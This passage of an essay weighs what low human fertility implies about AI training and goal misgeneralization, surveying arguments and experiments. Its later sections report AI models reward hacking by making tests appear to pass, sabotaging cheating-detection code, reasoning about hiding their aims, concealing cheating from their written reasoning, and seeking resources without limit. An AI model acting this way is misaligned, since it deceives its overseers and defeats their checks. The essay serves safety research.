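| 1.6 | 76% | 44% | 7% |
| 1.5 | 71% | 36% | 3.5% |
| 0.8 | 38% | 6% | 0.006% |

Unlike most shortfalls, a shortfall in births compounds, because a missing child also means missing grandchildren and great-grandchildren. A baker who makes 71 loaves a day when his employer asked for 100 will probably still be making 71 in ten years. But an overseer who wanted descendants could be fairly satisfied with the first generation and appalled by the tenth.

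Spears and Geruso (2025), two economists at the University of Texas, argue in *After the Spike* that the world is heading for depopulation, with each generation smaller than the one before. Spears told Life & Letters (2025) that American birth rates would be low enough to cause this, without falling to South Korea's level. According to an extract from the book in Literary Hub, if the whole world averaged 1.6 children per two adults, the population could fall from a peak of 10 billion to below 2 billion within three hundred years. About 120 billion people have been born so far, and on this path fewer than 30 billion more ever would be.

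How long extinction takes matters a great deal, even if it is the only difference between a fertility rate just below replacement and a rate of zero, as a reply to the "pretty good" post claims. With no births, humanity would be gone in about a century. At a constant 1.5 births per woman, eight billion people would take 68 generations, or roughly two thousand years, to dwindle to one. Crooked Timber's *A book review from Inside Story* (2025) notes that a decline to zero follows only from the assumption that fertility stays below replacement indefinitely. Spears and Geruso expect something to interrupt the decline before only a few people are left, such as a disaster that a small population couldn't survive or one that made people poorer and raised their birth rates. Natural selection might also restore larger families before then.

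A slow decline is less dangerous than a sudden one because people have time to reverse it, but they may not use that time. Spears and Geruso found 26 countries where women's average lifetime births had fallen below 1.9 since 1950, and none of these countries has returned to replacement level. They also point out that a shrinking society looks ordinary. A visitor to a playground couldn't tell whether local families averaged 1.6 children or 2.1.

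A mild fertility shortfall compounds, so it is harmless only if something stops it in time. Spears and Geruso calculate that each decade of delay in returning to replacement fertility makes the population that eventually stabilizes 8 percent smaller. The return would stop the decline but not reverse it. After ten generations at 1.5 children per woman, a population would need about nineteen generations at 2.5 to regain its original size.

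### Harm to other people

A couple who stop at two children take nothing from their neighbors, but their choice can still affect other people. At a fertility rate of 1.5, each generation of workers has to support a retired generation about 1.4 times its size (2.1/1.5). Spears and Geruso think that progress depends on having many people to make discoveries, and that depopulation would come too late to do much about climate change.

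They don't blame parents for this. They think everyone should be free to choose the size of their family, and that societies should make it easier to have children. France and South Korea both leave the choice to individuals, yet France's birth rate is more than twice South Korea's. Small families may do some harm when nearly everyone has them, but this harm is gradual and unintended. It's very different from the harm people fear from an AI that takes their resources by force.

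It is harder to say whether depopulation harms the people who are never born. They don't exist, so they can't be worse off, but Spears and Geruso still think a future with many more good lives would be better.

### Status and food

Even if people show restraint about having children, they may not show it about other things. Suppose each of dynomight's seven goals independently had a 90 percent chance of staying moderate when people became powerful. The chance that all seven stayed moderate would be 48 percent (0.9⁷).

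People get full at each meal, but they can still overeat for decades. About two in five American adults have obesity, largely because companies sell cheap food that appeals to evolved tastes more strongly than anything our ancestors ate. This harms mostly the people who eat the food, but the desire for meat also harms animals. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, and most of these animals live in factory farms. Having smaller families has not led people in rich societies to treat these animals better. A reply to the "pretty good" post observes that people are consistently nice to one another but much less so to weaker creatures, and that an AI might treat people the way people treat ants.

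Status may be the hardest drive to satisfy because a person's rank, unlike their number of children, depends on how everyone else is doing. If everyone in an office works ten more hours a week to get promoted, they all lose their evenings and nobody gains an advantage. In *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, the AI researcher Eli Tyre argues that many people still pursue status very effectively in modern surroundings. dynomight considers giving the status drive 11 out of 10, in case modern people want status more than their ancestors did. In Overcoming Bias' *We Moderns Are Status-Mad*, Hanson traces much of modern life to the particular way humans evolved to detect status. He thinks this made the last few centuries go surprisingly well in some ways and surprisingly badly in others.

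The desire for status may also be one reason families are small, as it was among the Italian noblemen who sent their daughters to convents. In such cases, a small family results partly from people pursuing status very hard, so we can't treat it as evidence of restraint in general.

Most people pursue status in moderation. They take vacations, turn down jobs that would keep them from their families, and retire when they can afford to. But the damage a drive can do depends heavily on the few people in whom it has no limit, especially if they have power. The average Mongol herdsman's contentment, for example, would have been poor evidence about whether Genghis Khan's neighbors were safe.

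## What does low fertility tell us about trained AI systems?

Low fertility shows that a process can shape minds for thousands of generations without giving them the goal it rewarded. Whether AI training will do the same depends on how closely it resembles natural selection, which we can't learn from fertility data. Experiments on AI models are better evidence about current systems, and the results so far are mixed.

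### Two arguments from the same facts

The pessimistic argument runs as follows:

1. Natural selection kept whatever spread genes, and it produced people.
2. When people gained power and wealth, they pursued other things at the expense of genetic success.
3. AI training resembles natural selection in the respects that led to this.
4. So a trained AI that gains power will probably pursue something other than what its training rewarded.
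5. Whatever it pursues would probably leave little room for people.
6. So powerful AI would probably be a disaster.

The optimistic argument starts from the same history:

1. Natural selection gave people drives that only roughly served genetic success.
2. When people gained power and wealth, they mostly kept these drives in balance.
3. AI training resembles natural selection in the respects that kept them in balance.
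4. So a trained AI that gains power will probably have a mixture of moderate goals, even if they aren't quite what its trainers wanted.
5. People could live alongside such an AI.

Both arguments depend on premise 3, but they require different resemblances between AI training and natural selection. The pessimistic argument requires that training reward behavior without controlling the motives behind it, while the optimistic argument requires that training produce whatever makes people stop at two children. An AI could pursue something other than its trainers' objective, as humans pursue goals other than maximizing their descendants, and still lack the satiation that makes human parents harmless.

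Small families are better evidence for the pessimist's premise 2 than for the optimist's, since some people with few children pursue status without limit. They are no evidence for the pessimist's premise 5, because small families don't crowd anyone out.

### Selection built rewards and learning

Genes shape a person's values indirectly, by building a brain that learns and reward circuits that make some experiences pleasant and others painful. The person's values develop from these over a lifetime. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly changes the parameters that produce an AI's behavior.

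The AI researcher Quintin Pope emphasizes this difference in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (A "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in an AI's abilities that leaves its safety training behind.) If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Selection could favor some reward circuits over others, but it couldn't correct a particular person who learned to want the wrong thing. Pope says no sensible developer would train an AI this way, because it wastes nearly all the computing power.

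Pope also denies that low fertility is a case of misgeneralization. Modern people's brains learned their values from a world with schools, television and condoms, not on the savanna before a move to the city. He therefore treats ancestral and modern humans as two separate training runs of the same design. If he is right, the difference between them shows how much the training environment matters, but not what an already trained system does in a new environment.

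This is a good description of the part of low fertility that comes from learning, such as people's sense of how many children are normal. It works less well for the part that comes from the pleasure of sex, a very old reward that people don't have to learn from their surroundings and that contraception has separated from births.

Pope compares drawing lessons from evolution to studying a car company whose cars exploded because it used landmines as hubcaps. Once we know the cause, we can learn nothing from the explosions about cars with ordinary hubcaps.

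The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training, so his 2025 review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, uses a story as its analogy instead. A demigod called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a learning brain and sensible drives, tests them in Africa, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, people are taking birth control pills, using Ozempic to suppress the hunger she gave them, and satisfying their urge to explore by playing video games indoors. Ev stands for the programmers, the drives stand for the rewards they choose, and a human lifetime stands for an AI's training.

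People created most of the new conditions themselves. Byrnes expects AIs that can keep learning on their own to do the same, because they will invent options that nobody could have included in a test. Pope's point about separate training runs then becomes a reason for concern, because an AI that keeps learning in a world it has changed is in effect in a new training run with its old rewards, much like a child born in 2025. Pope's objection is strongest when the human case is applied to a model that developers train, freeze and release. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that the models then available did little lasting learning of their own.

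Ev's surprise doesn't show that the result was bad for anyone. Byrnes points out that Ev is fictional, so we can decide for ourselves what she wanted.

### Knowing what the trainers want

Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection couldn't favor people who wanted it. Language models, by contrast, learn from an enormous amount of human writing before developers train them to behave in particular ways. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that the models therefore understand ideas like honesty and helpfulness early on, which makes these ideas more likely to guide what they do. One of Byrnes's readers adds that the human writing includes court rulings and thousands of philosophy books, a far more detailed specification than hunger and pain.

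But understanding a goal is different from having it. Biologists have understood inclusive fitness for about sixty years without adopting it as their purpose in life. This is weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because biologists learn the concept after their main drives have formed, and nothing trains them to act on it. If people had understood fitness for the last ten thousand generations, those who wanted it might have left more descendants, and most of us might want it now.

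Language models also have concepts of goals that trainers don't want them to pursue. "Help the user", "look helpful to whoever is grading" and "get a high score" may all lead to the same answer during training, so a model that has a concept of the right goal may still learn to pursue one of the others.

Byrnes also discusses the AI researcher Beren Millidge's argument that good values should extend further than abilities. People generally find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. Someone with no idea how to make a super-plague can still firmly oppose making one, so an AI could learn human preferences about things nobody can do yet. Byrnes replies that this helps only if the AI's wish to follow those preferences lasts as its ideas and options change.

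### Correcting mistakes

Natural selection has had under three generations to respond to the contraceptive pill. AI developers can correct a model much faster. They can test it in thousands of invented situations, look for warning signs in its internal workings, and retrain it when they find a problem. They can also show it what to do through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example responses. Google DeepMind's interpretability team attributes Gemini's safety properties to this method.

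Byrnes accepts that close supervision makes a big difference, and that Ev gave humans none for 100,000 years. He doubts that people can supervise an AI that develops new ideas faster than they can follow. Developers also have to notice a problem before they can correct it. Ev could have discovered low fertility by counting babies, but developers have no equally simple way to check an AI's motives.

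### Where human satiation comes from

People stop eating partly because food becomes less rewarding as they fill up. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* describes a simple way to model this, in which the reward is the reduction in the distance between the body's current state and its ideal state. The 2025 paper shows that an agent maximizing this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the ideal. For example, suppose the ideal level of some nutrient is 10 and discomfort is the square of the distance from it:

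| Current level | Discomfort before one more unit | Discomfort after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 25 | 11 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The same unit of food is very rewarding to a hungry animal and unpleasant to a full one.

The desire for children probably doesn't have a fixed ideal level like this, because the number people want has changed too quickly. Pregnancy is hard on the body, small children take up time and sleep, and parents also want money, friends and a career. People stop at two largely because a third child would compete with these other wants.

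An AI doesn't get full or need sleep, and it might run many copies of itself, so the limits on a parent's attention needn't apply to it. But training can impose some limits. A program that already passes every test gets no extra reward for further improvement, and developers can penalize a model for using too much time or computing power. Language models may also learn moderation from human writing, since most of the people who wrote it wanted moderate amounts of things.

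How developers combine an AI's goals into one score also affects whether it balances them. Suppose an AI can divide ten units of effort between goals A and B. If its score is 1.1A + B, it does best by putting everything into A, for a score of 11. If its score is √A + √B, it gets only about 3.2 by putting everything into A but about 4.5 by splitting its effort equally. Diminishing returns therefore favor balance even if nobody tells the AI to balance its goals. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, suspect that language models' training usually adds scores together as in the first formula.

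An AI may keep using more resources even if its goal has a fixed target. An AI that wanted only to have exactly two paperclips could always become slightly more certain that it had them by building another camera to watch them. People stop checking because it is tedious and they have other things to do. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares claim more broadly that an AI with many complicated preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it will always have a use for more matter and energy.

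Carlsmith answers that an AI won't seize more resources just because it has a use for them. The AI also has to want them more than it dislikes the methods required and fears the consequences of failing. Many people would always like more money, but very few rob banks. His answer is less reassuring if an AI becomes so powerful that it could take over easily and in many ways.

### Early experiments on misgeneralization

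The best-known early demonstration used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent dodges obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained agents on levels with the coin always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles skillfully.

For human ancestors, sex nearly always carried a chance of children, just as running right always led to the coin in the game. Varying the training fixed the problem in the game. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each level could find coins anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that used a different learning method went for the coin after practicing on the new levels without being told its score there.

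These experiments showed that misgeneralization happens in artificial networks and that more varied training can prevent it. But the agents were tiny and couldn't take instructions in words, such as "get the coin."

### Do language models stop when they have enough?

Researchers can tell a language model its target, then watch whether it stops when it reaches it. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave two small models several tests of this kind, with ten trials of 100 steps each. At each step, the model read a few numbers describing its situation and the reward for its last action, then chose how much to consume.

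When the models had to keep one quantity near a target despite random disturbances, they mostly succeeded. With two such quantities, they often began consuming far too much of one, even though overshooting lowered their reward, and one model took more at each step than at the last. When two goods brought diminishing returns, the models frequently put everything into one and ignored the other, but they did much better after a hint to balance them. When they harvested a renewable resource, one model often took too little, while the other took enough to slow the resource's regrowth but never used it up.

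The failures usually began after a period of good play, and the models seldom recovered. Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this to a runaway optimizer that pursues one thing without limit. But the models might instead have been copying their own recent actions, as a person might keep eating from a bowl of peanuts without wanting any more. A later abstract of *BioBlue* favors this explanation, though it doesn't explain why the problem appears only with more than one objective. If the models were copying themselves, they had no unlimited desire, and breaking up the repetition might help more than changing what they value. Both models were far weaker than the best ones available now.

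More recent experiments show that an agent can be moderate nearly all the time and still cause a collapse. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), groups of AI agents shared a resource for up to 120 rounds. With the paper's proposed method, they normally harvested almost exactly half of the resource, which was the sustainable amount. They kept this up for the whole game in a fishery, but in a pasture half the groups had destroyed the resource by round 12, typically by taking nearly everything in a single round. If the risk of collapse was the same in every round, it was about 5.6 percent per round (1 − 0.5^(1/12)), and only about one group in a thousand would last all 120 rounds.

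Agents can also do too little. In *MerchantBench* (2026), language models ran simulated online stores, and some gradually stopped managing them. On a measure of sustained activity, human operators scored 100 percent, while models using one common setup ranged from 10.6 to 99.4 percent. Other models stayed active but stopped working toward the goal of increasing the store's net assets. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) gave learning agents bounded rewards. In one setting, most agents reached their goal at some point in training but had largely stopped reaching it by the end. Bounded rewards can therefore produce an agent that is satisfied without doing its task.

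These agents didn't behave much like a parent who stops at two children and takes up gardening, but they were given narrow tasks and had no other pursuits available.

### What models learn from gaming their scores

In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those tricks worked. One trick made a program exit early so that the tests appeared to pass. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began misbehaving in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write code to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims in about half of its responses.

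How the model understood the cheating seems to have mattered as well as the reward. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable in this setting, the model cheated just as often but showed far less of the other misbehavior. Similarly, a person who bluffs in poker doesn't usually become a liar at work, because everyone knows bluffing is part of the game. Natural selection shaped people's drives without any comparable instructions about what their rewards meant.

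Google has since described a case in which a correction hid a problem instead of solving it. In a small training run that wasn't part of any released model, a penalty for cheating also affected the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to cheating became 61 percent less frequent during training, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the signs rose in proportion to actual cheating, unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4/11.2 ≈ 4.1).

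Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that the released model didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe continuing failures across the industry, including leading models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while working as agents in test scenarios.

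Much of this misbehavior has no counterpart in human fertility. A model that makes failing tests appear to pass gets the score its trainers set up without producing the working program they wanted. Genes can't cheat natural selection in this way, because it favors whichever genes spread, by whatever method, and nobody had a further goal that they could fail to meet. AI developers' scores may not measure what they want, and their models may also come to pursue something other than the scores. Low fertility is relevant only to the second problem.

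### Must safe motives resemble human ones?

AIs might still be safe even if they end up with strange drives, as Yudkowsky and Soares predict. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote his essay, finds strange AI motives quite plausible. He also accepts that if an AI with slightly wrong values shaped the whole future, people would probably find the resulting world worthless. But he thinks developers should build AIs that follow instructions safely, which requires much less than building one fit to rule the universe.

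Carlsmith thinks an AI's reasons for refusing to do certain things matter most for this purpose. An AI with a rule against lying checks whether what it is about to say is a lie. It doesn't try to minimize the number of lies in the world, so it has no reason to take over the world to prevent them. The concepts behind such a rule needn't closely match human ones. Image-recognition programs make some mistakes no person would, yet many are reliable enough to use.

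But rules can have gaps. Catholic couples who obeyed their church's ban on contraceptives could still avoid having children by having sex only on infertile days. An AI that badly wanted a forbidden result might likewise find a method its rules didn't cover. Carlsmith recognizes this problem and would limit an AI's opportunities to misbehave as well as shape its motives. He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on the strange motives of AIs smarter than people.

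Low fertility provides little evidence about whether Carlsmith's approach would work. Natural selection never trained people to obey anyone who wanted them to have more children, so the fact that people have small families doesn't show how well a trained habit of refusing certain actions would last.

### How much weight should one species carry?

Although there are eight billion of us, humanity is a single example because we all inherited our drives from the same evolutionary history. Other animals provide more examples of drives that misfire. Male jewel beetles in Australia, for instance, try to mate with brown beer bottles. But no other species can plan decades ahead and rebuild its surroundings.

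One example is enough to refute the claim that rewarding a result always produces a mind that wants it. Byrnes accepts evolution as such an example, and Pope's objections don't apply to this use of it. But to estimate how often AI training will go wrong, we need to know how similar it is to natural selection. Suppose we put the chance of an AI adopting the wrong goal at 90 percent if the two processes are alike in the relevant ways and, based on tests of models, at 30 percent if they aren't. The overall risk would be 36 percent if there were a 10 percent chance that they are alike (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3), and 60 percent if there were a 50 percent chance. These numbers are invented, but they show that the estimate depends heavily on whether the processes are alike, which more research on birth rates would not settle.

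For models in use today, direct tests should count for much more than the human case. Researchers can repeat tests and change one part of the training at a time to see what happens, as they did when they moved the coin or told a model that cheating was allowed. Tests are less informative about an AI that has spent years inventing things and changing the world around it, because nobody has observed one. Human history is the closest available example, so it deserves some weight in that case, mainly as a reason not to assume that a model's good behavior in tests will last.
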